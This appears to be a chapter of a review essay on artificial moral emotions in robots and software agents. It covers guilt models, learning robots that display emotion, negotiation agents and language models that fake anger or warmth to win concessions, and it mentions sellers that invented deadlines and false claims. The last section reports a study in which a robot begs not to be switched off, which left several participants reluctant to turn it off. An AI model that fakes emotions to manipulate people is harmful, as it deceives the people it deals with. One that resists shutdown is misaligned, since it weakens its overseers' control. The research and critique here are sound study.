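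### The case for deeper moral emotions

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin gives broader reasons for the approach. Some researchers hold that sound ethical judgement needs emotional input, and psychologists have linked guilt to constructive change in people. Arkin hopes to protect the dignity of children and old people by adding compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse to the robots that look after them. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project on robots that must reconcile the conflicting verdicts of different ethical theories.

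Arkin also warns that artificial emotions are designed to foster attachment to machines, which can do harm if unchecked. The drone's modeled guilt carries little of that risk because the people it affects never see it. A care robot that expressed remorse to a lonely resident would carry the risk, because it would display its guilt as well as use it to restrain its behavior.

A more practical obstacle to using the adaptor in a care home is that it makes a robot safer by removing options. This is sensible for weapons, but a care robot can also do harm by failing to act. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a care robot whose patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot has orders to consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, but the connection is down. It has information showing that the painkiller would be harmless.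 If guilt over an earlier mistake had disabled its ability to give medicine, the patient would be left in pain.

Scheutz shows why simple additions to a robot's decision rules cause problems. An engineer can forbid a harmful action, but the robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong. If the engineer forbids inaction as well, the robot may find every choice forbidden. It could then pick the choice with the highest utility, but only if the utilities include moral considerations as well as practical ones, and the right balance between the two changes with the situation. For example, it is normally reasonable for a robot to count the energy needed to carry a person, but that energy should not matter when the person is badly wounded and needs a hospital.

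Scheutz concludes that designers must build moral competence deep into a robot's architecture, including the ability to notice harm. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts up under a cat, frightens it and makes it sprain its ankle does not detect the harm, so it cannot learn to avoid doing it again. The adaptor at least gives a robot a crude way to notice harm. But Scheutz mainly asks for explicit norms and the ability to reason about them and justify breaking them. Scheutz mentions empathy only as something that would probably influence a human carer in the same position, so the argument gives moral emotions limited support.

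Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, give emotions a central role in robot morality. They object that a robot governed by rules must recognise every situation to which a rule applies and foresee the consequences of its actions. They would rather have the robot learn right and wrong from its own experience and from other people's reactions. In their main example, a robot watches one person hit another and hears a cry of pain. It treats the cry as a bad outcome and lowers its estimate Q(s, a) of the value of hitting, as if it had hit the person itself. It also works out who caused the harm, and may step in. They treat shame as the expectation of other people's contempt or punishment, and pride as the expectation of their praise.

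Unlike the adaptor, which responds only after harm is done, such a robot could learn that hitting is bad before it had ever hit anyone. But the proposal is an untested outline, and Balkenius and colleagues accept that the robot would pick up the morality of whoever it grew up with. They cite a classic study in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. The robot would also rely on visible reactions, and a person it deceives successfully does not cry out, so it would have no reason to lower the value of deceiving.

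*Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* likewise treats Arkin's architecture as falling short of full moral autonomy, which it argues requires an agent to have motivation of its own. This may be an advantage in a weapon, because a military lawyer can read the governor's prohibitions and the adaptor's limits before the mission. Values that a robot had absorbed from the people around it would be much harder to inspect.

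### When guilt pays

Arkin's robot has guilt because its designers impose it. *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) starts from Arkin's counter and threshold and examines whether guilt would survive among agents free to drop it. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, two cooperators get 1 point each per round and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A guilt-prone agent defects in the first round, loses γ points as penance, and cooperates from then on. Agents tend to copy others who score higher, so successful strategies spread.

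Guilt fails as a restraint if agents feel it regardless of what their partner does. Over ten rounds, a guilt-prone agent that meets an unrepentant defector loses 1.1 points as penance and then one point in each of nine rounds. It finishes with −10.1 points, while the defector finishes with 18. Defectors took over the population at every level of penance.

Pereira and colleagues then made guilt conditional, so that an agent pays only if its partner has cooperated or is also doing penance. Two such agents each pay 1.1 once and earn 9 from later cooperation, finishing on 7.9. Against an unrepentant defector, a conditional agent simply keeps defecting and loses nothing. Compared in pairs, these agents have the advantage over defectors of both kinds, those who never do penance and those who do it but go on defecting, when

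c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where c is what it costs to cooperate, b is the benefit to the partner and Ω is the number of rounds. In the example c is 1, b is 2 and Ω is 10, so the penance must cost between 1 and 9 points. Above 9, it costs more than all the later cooperation is worth. Below 1, an agent can afford to do penance every round and keep cheating. With a penance of 0.5, it would finish on 13 against a reformed partner, who would finish on −9.5. Pereira and colleagues liken this to pretending to feel guilty. When all the strategies competed at once the range was narrower, and guilt-prone agents were the most common type only for penances between about 1 and 1.5. With a benefit four times the cost, the range widened to between about 1 and 5.

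In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) deducted points from agents for checking whether a partner was sorry, because checking takes effort. When every agent could meet every other, only conditional guilt survived, and only if the deduction was small. Results were better on a grid of 900 agents that each met four neighbours. With a benefit of 2 and little or no deduction for checking, conditional guilt dominated for penances from about 1 to 8. In networks where a few agents had many connections, and with a benefit of 4, even unconditional guilt became common, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters that protected them from exploiters. But on the grid with the same higher benefit, agents that always cooperated and never felt guilt often did best, so cooperation does not always need guilt.

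These results are hard to apply to Arkin's robot, whose guilt has to be unconditional because the laws of war protect civilians however the enemy behaves. Pereira and colleagues give war as an example of when it makes no sense to feel guilty towards someone trying to harm you. The models do not show that a guilty drone would lose a war, because civilians are not players in these games, but they do suggest that an army facing a less scrupulous enemy would be tempted to raise the limits or override the adaptor. In a care home, conditional guilt would be wrong, since the robot would regret hurting a resident only if that resident had behaved well or apologised.

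As in the adaptor, the "guilt" in these models is a penalty followed by a change in behaviour. The philosophers Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor point out in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad* that evolutionary games cannot represent an emotional state. The models can show which behaviour succeeds, and researchers then infer that an emotion causing such behaviour in people would have been useful to them.

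The lower limit on γ matters most for machines that talk. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, Rosenstock says that for a chatbot, an apology is "basically free". An AI with bad aims could pretend to be sorry and then offend again, and users would have no way to tell. Arkin's helicopter never apologises, but its penance is a real penalty because it loses its weapons.

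## A robot that shows how its learning is going: the Delft experiment

An apology that a robot can make whatever its internal state reveals little about that state. Joost Broekens, a computer scientist at Leiden University, wants a robot's expressions to come instead from the temporal-difference error, a number the robot needs in order to learn. This error, the δ in the Q-learning formula, measures how much better or worse things turned out than the robot had estimated. In theory, people who see it expressed on the robot's face should understand how its learning is going.

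A reinforcement learner has to try actions that it doesn't rate highly, or it would never discover better ones. A teacher should leave an exploring robot alone and correct one that has learned the wrong thing. *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* (Broekens and Chetouani, 2021) points out that the two look the same, and describes an imagined household robot, newly bought, that wanders around a bedroom. Its owner thinks it is lost, leads it back to the living room, watches it return to the bedroom and rings the dealer. If the robot instead looks joyful as it wanders, the owner guesses that it is learning. When the owner pulls it away, it shows distress, then fear, and the owner lets go.

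The owner in this story understands the robot better, but has also given in to it. A robot that had not yet learned about stairs could show the same distress if its owner pulled it back from the top of a staircase.

### From an error to an expression

The robot in the Delft experiment learned by SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. SARSA computes the error from the action a′ that the robot actually takes next, rather than the best one available:

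δ = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The robot then corrects its estimate by adding α · δ to Q(s, a), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

In Broekens's theory, all emotions are manifestations of such errors. Joy is the positive kind and distress the negative. Hope is a positive error that arises when the robot simulates what may happen next, and fear is a negative error in the same simulation. In an invented example, a robot receives a reward of 1 each time it turns its eyes red on request, and no later reward follows. Its learning rate is 0.5 and its first estimate is 0.2.

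| Correct answer | Estimate before | Error | Estimate after | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.6 | joy |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.8 | joy |
| Third | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.9 | none |

The Delft robot showed joy only for errors above 0.2, so it would stop showing joy at the third correct answer. If the reward then failed to arrive, the error would be 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 and the robot would show distress. On the first attempt, a missing reward would have produced an error of −0.2 and no display.

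Broekens and Chetouani count this fading in the theory's favour, because people's joy also wears off when a pleasure is repeated. It is awkward for a teacher, though, because the robot's face goes blank when its errors shrink, whether it has mastered red or its estimates have settled on a bad habit. A stranger could also easily mistake the robot's joy, which means "better than expected", for "I'm good at this". Broekens and Chetouani are unsure that joy is the right expression for learning that is going well, and they suggest that a long run of negative errors might be clearer as frustration than as distress.

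The display meets Li and colleagues' condition for transparency because it reflects a variable that shapes the robot's decisions. The designers also know exactly which variable controls the robot's facial expression, unlike researchers who look for emotions inside a language model.

### Teaching three colours

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea at Delft University of Technology. They asked 61 adults to teach NAO, a small humanoid robot, the meaning of red, green and blue. In each round, the robot asked for a colour, the person named one, and the robot changed its eye colour and asked whether it was right.

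Twenty people taught a robot with no emotions, which made neutral remarks such as "Okay" and "Thank you". Another 20 taught a robot that expressed emotions through poses and exclamations, such as "Hooray" for joy and "Oh no, it will go wrong" for fear. The remaining 21 taught a robot that did the same and also named the colour it hoped for or feared. To produce hope and fear, the robot simulated its best-known response to each of the three commands before each round. It then displayed the emotion corresponding to the largest expected error, if that error exceeded 0.2 in either direction.

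The emotions made no significant difference to how many rounds the robot needed or to how people taught. To measure teaching, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens counted how often people asked for a colour the robot already knew while others remained unlearned, and how often they switched colours after a success or a failure.

The questionnaires showed little more. On a five-point scale, people rated the emotional robot 3.69 for novelty and the robot without emotions 3.24. That difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .034; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time). The emotional robot also seemed more alive (3.27 against 2.89), but this difference was significant only on an uncorrected test. It didn't seem significantly more likeable or intelligent. The novelty result is fragile, because the overall test on that questionnaire was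 not significant (p = .120), and the robot that explained its hopes and fears did not seem significantly more novel than the one without emotions.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that in simple tasks such expressions "do not help nor hurt". That conclusion is too firm, because an experiment with about 20 people in a group can reliably detect only large differences. The experiment also had no usable measure of understanding. The researchers did not ask the teachers which colours the robot knew or what it would do next. One questionnaire did include a scale for perspicuity, roughly how clear and easy to learn something seems, but the researchers dropped it because people's answers were so inconsistent. The experiment shows that the emotions did not visibly change the teaching, but leaves open whether anyone understood the robot better.

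### What a fair test would need

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens blame the task. Anyone can keep track of three colours, so the teachers learned little new from the robot's emotions. The emotions also gave them nothing to act on. If the robot is afraid of a particular colour, the researchers ask, should the teacher stop teaching it that colour? And because the teacher chose every colour, the robot never steered its own learning in a direction that somebody might want to stop.

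They propose three conditions for future experiments. The task must be too complex for the teacher to follow fully by watching, the emotion must show the teacher how to improve the robot's actions, and the robot must have enough autonomy for the teacher to step in. The robot's fear might then warn of danger ahead, and its hope might reveal that it expects a benefit that isn't there. Researchers could count how often people intervene constructively.

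This is a sensible design, though the explanation came after the result. The condition about useful information is hard for the theory to meet, because a temporal-difference error doesn't show how to do better. The teacher has to supply that from knowledge of the task, as the owner at the top of the stairs would.

A complex task may not be enough either, because people can tell a lot from behaviour alone. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of a robot learning to clean a room and a robot arm learning to push a box of medication to a target. Neither had any emotional display. After clips from early, middle and late in the training, people estimated how much of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates rose steadily and matched the robots' actual progress, including which robot was ahead at each stage. But some people denied that the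 robots were learning at all, and one wrote, "I see no evidence of learning here". An emotional display can add the most in such cases, when the robot's internal estimates are changing but its behaviour hasn't yet improved.

### Studies that report a gain

Several experiments have had more encouraging results than the one in Delft. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese and Sciutti (2020) had 23 people teach the humanoid robot iCub to point at balls in a set order by giving it positive or negative feedback with a joystick. In one session the robot just pointed. In the other, its face reacted to the temporal-difference error, its hand wavered when it was uncertain, and it looked at the ball it had chosen before pointing.

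People began giving feedback to the expressive robot earlier, while it was looking at the ball. With the mechanical robot they began, on average, about halfway through the pointing. They evidently understood sooner what the expressive robot was going to do, which made it more transparent. But Matarese and Sciutti credit the robot's gaze, and looking at a ball doesn't express emotion. A robot with a blank face could do it too. People also rated the expressive robot as more likeable and more capable of feeling joy, but neither of these helps anyone to teach it.

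People gave negative feedback when the robot's hand wavered, and this feedback was slightly negative even when the robot was about to choose correctly. Looking uncertain could therefore cause a robot that learns from feedback to lower its estimate of a right answer's value. Matarese, Sciutti and Rea report in *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* that teachers understood iCub's learning better when it was expressive, that its movements revealed more than its face, and that people sometimes misread the uncertain movements.

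Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues at the University of Naples built on this work in *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*. They had 28 people play a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with a robot. The robot guessed a code of two coloured balls, and the person rated each guess from −3 to 3. The robot reacted to everyone's ratings with joy or sadness. For half of the people, it also showed what the researchers call hope, by pointing quickly and firmly when its estimates had settled, and fear, by pointing hesitantly when they had not. The group had tried out such gestures in *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot's Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction* (2021), an online study that Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens judge inconclusive about transparency.

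The Naples robot's hope is highest when it has nothing left to learn, but the Delft robot's hope disappears at that point, so someone who had learned to read one would misread the other.

About three quarters of the people with the more expressive Mastermind robot believed that it had learned from their ratings, compared with half of those with the other robot. With 14 people in each group, the difference was not significant (p = .18), and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a "slight increase" in transparency. People tended more clearly to rate the expressive robot kindly, giving it an average of 0.93, compared with 0.09 for the other (p = .07). The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to empathise more with the expressive robot. Such sympathy is a problem for a robot that learns from ratings, because a kind rating for a bad guess teaches it that the guess was good.

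The largest of these studies compared emotional expression with plain speech. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues had 108 people watch over a video link as a robot learned to move two cubes to positions the person had chosen. Participants were to press a stop button once they believed the robot had learned the task. One group watched a robot that talked to itself, with remarks such as "I am getting better" or "This is not good", a second watched one that showed facial expressions, and a third watched one that mixed the two. In all three groups, the temporal-difference error determined which remark or expression the robot used.

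People pressed the button sooner with the talking robot than with the one that used only facial expressions (p = .046). Angelopoulos and colleagues interpret this as greater transparency, but stopping sooner is an improvement only if the robot has learned by then. The gap between when the robot had learned and when people pressed the button did not differ significantly between the groups. Speech seems to have made people confident earlier without making them measurably more accurate. Because the experiment had no robot without both speech and facial expressions, we can't tell whether the expressions helped. They did affect how people saw the robot. People found the robot with only facial expressions more awkward than the talking one, and the robot that combined both warmer and more capable of feelings.

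### Would a progress bar do as well?

In the Delft task, three small lights on the robot's chest, one for each colour learned, would have shown the teacher exactly what to teach next, which joy and distress could not. But a progress display only works if somebody knows what finished learning looks like, and a robot exploring an unfamiliar house cannot tell how much is left to learn. The temporal-difference error is available even then. The proper non-emotional comparison, which none of these experiments included, is therefore a lamp that turns green when the error exceeds 0.2 and red when it falls below −0.2.

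Research on other displays gives no clear forecast. In *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency*, Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak showed 20 people what a household robot had heard, seen and inferred from their commands. They report that this helped, though the robot was following instructions rather than learning. In an experiment described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, Hirschmanner and others had a robot show on a tablet the words it had learned, and found no significant gain in transparency. *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports a better result with sounds. A robot used people's feedback to adjust the sounds that signalled it had finished, was progressing or was stuck, and people became significantly better at telling these states apart. This tested their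 understanding directly, and it is useful to know that a robot is stuck whether or not anyone regards that as an emotion.

The case for having a robot express emotion depends on people being able to read it without instruction. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban, 2026) found only modest recognition among 100 people who watched short clips of Reachy Mini, a robot with few moving parts. They identified anger and sadness fairly reliably, but pleasure much less so. They still found the robot warmer and more sociable when its expressions were positive. A teacher could therefore like such a robot without knowing what its expressions were meant to convey.

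Broekens's group has since changed the signal. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, went back to the comments of observers who had seen no learning and designed a display to correct them. Their signal, called Insight, is the average size of the last five errors, ignoring whether they were positive or negative:

Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + |δ₃| + |δ₄| + |δ₅|) / 5

Errors of 0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0 would give an Insight of 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. The minus sign is ignored, on the idea that the robot learns as much from a disappointment as from a pleasant surprise of the same size. In simulations of a cleaning robot, Insight peaked before the robot's rewards had visibly improved, so a teacher could in principle have seen early on that the robot was learning. Insight stayed above zero after the behaviour had settled, while the robot was still refining its estimates.

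Hilpert and colleagues want people to read the signal as an "Aha!" moment. By far the strongest signals came when the robot broke a vase. It had learned to avoid vases, so it hit them too rarely for the error to fade. A teacher who sees an "Aha!" over a broken vase may well think the robot is pleased with itself. A gauge labelled "surprise" would show the same number without that risk. The study used only simulations, so no teacher has yet seen either display.

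Hilpert and colleagues warn that people may overestimate an expressive robot's abilities, and that displays of distress or satisfaction could manipulate teachers into giving more feedback. Part of their safeguard is to compute the signal from real learning updates. But the Mastermind robot's hesitant and confident gestures in Naples also came from real updates, and its teachers still tended to rate it more kindly.

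## Computer agents that show anger and joy in negotiations

The teachers who rated the Mastermind robot kindly lost nothing by it, but a person who gives in to the other side's emotions in a negotiation loses money or points, which makes the effect of an emotional display easier to measure. Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch, a co-developer of EMA, ran a series of negotiation experiments at the University of Southern California. They kept a computer agent's actions the same and varied only the emotions it displayed.

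### Selling phones to an angry program

For *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (2011), de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had 150 students sell a consignment of mobile phones to an agent they knew was a program. They bargained over the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the student, and failing to agree earned nothing. More points meant a better chance of winning $100.

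The agent made everyone the same six offers, which rose in value from 110 to 285 points. After the student's first, third and fifth offers, one version showed anger, either on an animated face or in a message such as "I am starting to get really angry". Another version showed happiness, and a third kept a neutral face or wrote "Here is my offer". The researchers left out 24 students who settled early and counted how many points the rest gave up between their first and last offers.

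| Agent's emotion | Students | Average points conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 41 | 151 |
| None | 45 | 100 |
| Happiness | 40 | 48 |

The angry and happy agents' results differed by about $10 on a phone priced between $110 and $150, a significant difference (p < .01). Neither agent differed significantly from the one without emotion (p = .16 in both cases), so the experiment doesn't establish that showing anger works better than showing no emotion. Expressing emotion in text had much the same effect as showing it on a face.

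De Melo and colleagues think people read anger as a sign of strict limits and lower their demands to avoid losing the deal. A happy buyer seems likely to accept less, so people hold out. But this buyer had no limits. Its offers came from a list, so the students' extra concessions got them nothing.

### Reading an expression backwards

An appraisal program such as EMA works out an emotion from an event and an agent's goals. In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (2014), de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues argue that people do this calculation in reverse, working out the goals from the event and the emotion. The paper calls this reverse appraisal.

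Suppose a person and an agent are playing a prisoner's dilemma. The person cooperates, the agent defects and takes the points, and then its face shows regret. People feel regret about outcomes they dislike and blame themselves for, so the person infers that the agent judged the outcome that way. An agent that dislikes having exploited its partner presumably wants both of them to cooperate, so the person expects it to cooperate in the next round and becomes more willing to do so too. A smile would instead have suggested that the agent wanted to win at the person's expense.

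In the first of the paper's five experiments, 40 people played 25 rounds against an agent that defected once and then copied each person's previous move. With half of the people, the agent showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them. For the other half, the researchers swapped the two expressions. People cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first version and 23.8% with the second (p < .05). Both versions used the same faces and strategy, so the difference cannot have come simply from smiles putting people in a good mood.

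The second experiment tested whether the face was needed. De Melo and colleagues asked 926 people online to imagine one round of the game and then showed them the agent's reaction. Some saw a face, while others read the matching appraisal in words, such as "I like this outcome" for joy or "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" for regret. People then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the agent was to cooperate next.

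| What had happened | Reaction | No reaction shown | Face | Words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Both cooperated | Regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Agent exploited the person | Joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Agent exploited the person | Regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

This comes close to the non-emotional comparison that the robot studies lacked, because the sentences carry the same information without a face or an emotion word. The sentences worked about as well as the face, and showing both added little, so people were evidently responding to the information about the agent's goals. Showing joy after the agent had exploited someone made no difference, perhaps because people already assumed it would be pleased to have won.

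The other three experiments support the same account. When 1,256 people judged five expressions after each possible outcome, the expression had no overall effect on how much cooperation they expected, but it did have an effect in combination with the outcome. In a game with 145 students, the students' beliefs about how the agent had judged the outcome statistically accounted for the effects of its expressions on their next move.

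However, most of these people were imagining a game and reported their expectations rather than making choices. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* describes a later experiment that used the same patterns of expression in a repeated game. The expressions strongly affected how people felt, but what they did depended mainly on their partner's earlier moves.

People can also respond differently when they think a human controls the character. In another experiment from the same group, people conceded more to an angry on-screen character than to a neutral one, but the difference was significant only when they believed that a person controlled it. But *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues, 2018) found that when the expressions signalled an intention to compete, people cooperated as little with human-controlled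 characters as with programs.

### Information or lever

Reverse appraisal supports the idea that emotions make agents easier to understand. If an agent computes its expressions from its real goals, people can work out those goals without any training. But the 2014 paper also notes that a computer can "shape cooperation rates through judicious display of emotion", and an expression can do this without being connected to any goal.

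In these experiments, the agent that showed regret and the agent that smiled after exploiting people ran the same strategy, and the researchers had chosen the facial expressions for their effect. An agent built to value cooperation would have shown the same regret at the same moments, so players could not have told from the screen whether the regretful agent had been built that way.

A false signal does not always hurt the person who believes it. Cooperating works well against an agent that copies your last move, so the regretful face steered people towards a good strategy. The swapped expressions discouraged people from cooperating with a partner that would have matched every cooperative move. In the phone negotiation, false anger made the students concede more. Each use of an emotional display therefore has to be judged by whose interest it serves, including uses outside bargaining, such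 as companion apps that appeal to a user's feelings.

Over several rounds, people can compare an agent's expressions with its behaviour. In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation*, Antos, de Melo and colleagues (2011) had people bargain with several agents and then choose one to trust with their resources. Among the agents that showed emotion, people generally preferred those whose expressions fitted their actions. This preference offers some protection against clumsily faked emotion, but an agent that faked emotion consistently would go undetected. It also helps less in a single negotiation, such as buying a used car, where people see little of the agent's behaviour.

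De Melo and colleagues wrote in 2011 that if an agent met each person only once, it would be tempting to make it always angry, at least when the person had no more power than the agent. They argued against this because people usually negotiate with someone they will meet again, a reason that applies more to regular customers than to strangers.

### Would people let their agent fake it?

An agent that bargains on someone's behalf could fake emotions for that person's benefit. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). In one tactic, the agent expresses anger strategically to extract concessions. In another, it gets the opponent to think it likes them personally.

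Tactics using negative emotion were the least popular among 741 people, with an average score of 3.4. Misrepresenting facts and interests scored 3.7, tactics using positive emotion 4.9, and withholding information 5.1. People were thus inclined to allow fake warmth but not fake anger.

Mell and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting negative emotion as a form of deception and positive emotion as a way of building rapport. This distinction is hard to defend for a program. If an agent likes nobody, making an opponent think it likes them is as misleading as pretending to be angry, and the opponent is less likely to be on guard against it.

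Delegation may make people slightly more willing to deceive. Those who imagined programming an agent rated the deceptive tactics 4.17 on average, compared with 3.86 for those who imagined negotiating in person (p = .001). A second study, with 173 people, found a similar but non-significant gap (4.00 against 3.74). In some earlier research, however, people treated each other more fairly when they acted through agents.

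People's standards also shifted after a single negotiation. In *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), Mell, Lucas and Gratch reported an experiment in which people rated negotiating tactics before and after spending ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent. Among those who faced a tough agent, which opened by demanding nearly everything, approval of using negative emotion rose from 3.59 to 3.99. Among those who faced a fair agent, it fell from 3.93 to 3.50. The tough agents never lied, and half of them were polite throughout, so hard bargaining alone was enough to make people more willing to have their own agents fake anger. Widespread use of tough agents could therefore lead more people to use angry ones.

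Showing anger might not even win an agent more points. Half of the agents in this experiment were nasty, answering the complaint "Your offer sucks!" with "Well, so does your face!", but they won no more points than the nice ones. Tough agents did win more than fair ones, 36.6 points on average against 32.1. This doesn't refute the 2011 result, because the experiment had no neutral agent and the nice agents often showed sadness, which may have won concessions too. People concede more to human opponents who seem disappointed or worried.

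### Language models that bargain with emotions

Designers can now make a negotiator emotional by instructing a language model, without scripting faces and messages. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over 20 items priced between $50 and $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller. Before each of the buyer's turns, a program chose one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or neutral, and added a line like "You feel angry" to the buyer's instructions. The seller's instructions had no such line.

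The program found good sequences of emotions by a process modelled on evolution. It began with random sequences, tried them out in negotiations, kept the most successful and mixed or altered the rest. A negotiation that ended in a deal scored

R = α · b / (1 + log e)

where α is a fixed weight, e is the number of turns and b is how far the buyer pushed the price from the asking price towards the seller's cost. If a bicycle costs the seller $60, has an asking price of $100 and sells for $80, b is 0.5. A failed negotiation scored zero. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the anger suits the seller's offer or whether the buyer's statements are true, so the process selects emotions only for their effect.

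After one round of evolution, buyers saved 11.4% of the asking price and reached a deal 90% of the time. After five rounds, they saved 41.7% and always reached a deal. Among the sellers, GPT-5-mini tended to concede to constant anger or disgust, and DeepSeek to constant sadness or fear. Gemini resisted every constant emotion but conceded to the evolved sequences.

These effects are large, but the buyers practised against the same opponents they faced in the test. Long and colleagues also didn't evolve any non-emotional instructions, such as "hold your price" or "offer a little more", so much of the gain may come from the search itself rather than from emotion. They report that some sellers invented deadlines and made false claims about an item's condition. They attribute this to the evolutionary process, but that process didn't optimise the sellers' emotions, so the connection is unclear.

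Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) found in *Deal Me Maybe* that anger could ruin a negotiation. They gave emotions to both sides in negotiations over 350 products, using five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In half the trials, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no proper deal was possible.

| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Buyer walked away | Average discount when there was a deal |
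|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 87% | too few deals |
| Fear | 3.5% | 55% | 17.4% |
| None | 15.3% | 57% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30% | 10.1% |

The remaining negotiations ran out of turns. Sellers cut their prices about twice as much per round for angry buyers as for neutral ones, but negotiations with angry buyers were also shorter, so the total reduction may not have been larger. The angry buyers still usually rejected the offer.

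In the phone experiment, anger had only a display role, because the script fixed the offers. Telling a language model to act angry also changes its decisions, which gives anger a control role that the agent's owner may not want. The instructions for anger told the model to be firm, but Luca and colleagues got nearly the same results when they gave it only the emotion's name. A car buyer who uses an angry agent to get a lower price may therefore fail to reach a deal.

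This might discourage people from using crude fake anger, but developers are already working on more selective methods. *EmoDistill* (2026) describes training an agent to pick an emotion that suits the current state of the negotiation and to turn it into a move, such as a credible rejection. Both sides in the tests by Long and by Luca were language models, so the savings and deal rates are weak evidence of how much a person would concede to such an agent.

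### Human negotiators fake it too

A defender of these agents can reply that people have always used displays of emotion strategically. *Fifty Shades of Deception* (2018), a review of deception in negotiation, counts misleading displays of emotion as deception and notes that negotiators are often tempted to deceive. In *Signals of Emotion Regulation in a Social Dilemma*, Hoegen, Gratch and colleagues (2019) point out that people may control their facial expressions strategically because they know their partners react to them. If a buyer may feign anger, it seems odd to forbid the buyer's software to do the same.

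The reply is right that machines did not invent the tactic, but that would justify the software only if bluffing by people were acceptable, and the people in Mell's studies were reluctant to authorise it. Bluffing can also trouble the person who does it, which doesn't happen with software. *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?* reports that negotiators who deceived someone without being caught felt guilty, were less satisfied, and were less likely to choose the same counterpart again. Larger incentives made the guilt worse. An agent has no such reluctance unless somebody builds it in, and its owner may never learn which emotions it used.

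Long's program could also practice by trying dozens of emotional sequences on a simulated seller before settling on one, whereas a person learns to bluff over years of real negotiations. Because people cannot fully control their faces, a human scowl gives at least some information about what the person wants, but a program's scowl may give none.

An auditor could check a software agent's displayed anger against a log of how it judged each offer, which isn't possible with a human negotiator. The person on the other side would not see the log during the negotiation, but the agent could tell them its judgement in words. In the 2014 experiment, a plain sentence worked about as well as a facial expression, and it is easier to hold an agent's owner responsible for a false statement than for a misleading expression.

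## A robot that objects to being switched off

False anger can cost a negotiator money, but a false display of fear might make people reluctant to use one of their simplest safety checks, switching a machine off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested for this reluctance at the University of Duisburg-Essen with 85 people, nearly all students.

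### Ten minutes with NAO

The participants believed they were helping to improve the robot's conversation. Each spent about ten minutes alone with NAO, the small humanoid also used in Delft. They planned a week of activities with it and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose NAO's lines from a script. With some people NAO was sociable, and told anyone who picked pizza that it had once eaten one as big as itself. With the others it was purely functional and said, "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue."

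The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." With 42 people, NAO stayed silent. With the other 43, it said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared that it would not get bright again.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it (2%). The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) gives the figures for each style of conversation.

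| Conversation | Robot's response | People who left it on | Average hesitation of those who switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | objected | about a quarter of 21 | 6.2 seconds |
| Sociable | silent | none | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | objected | over a third of 22 | 14.4 seconds |
| Functional | silent | one | 4.3 seconds |

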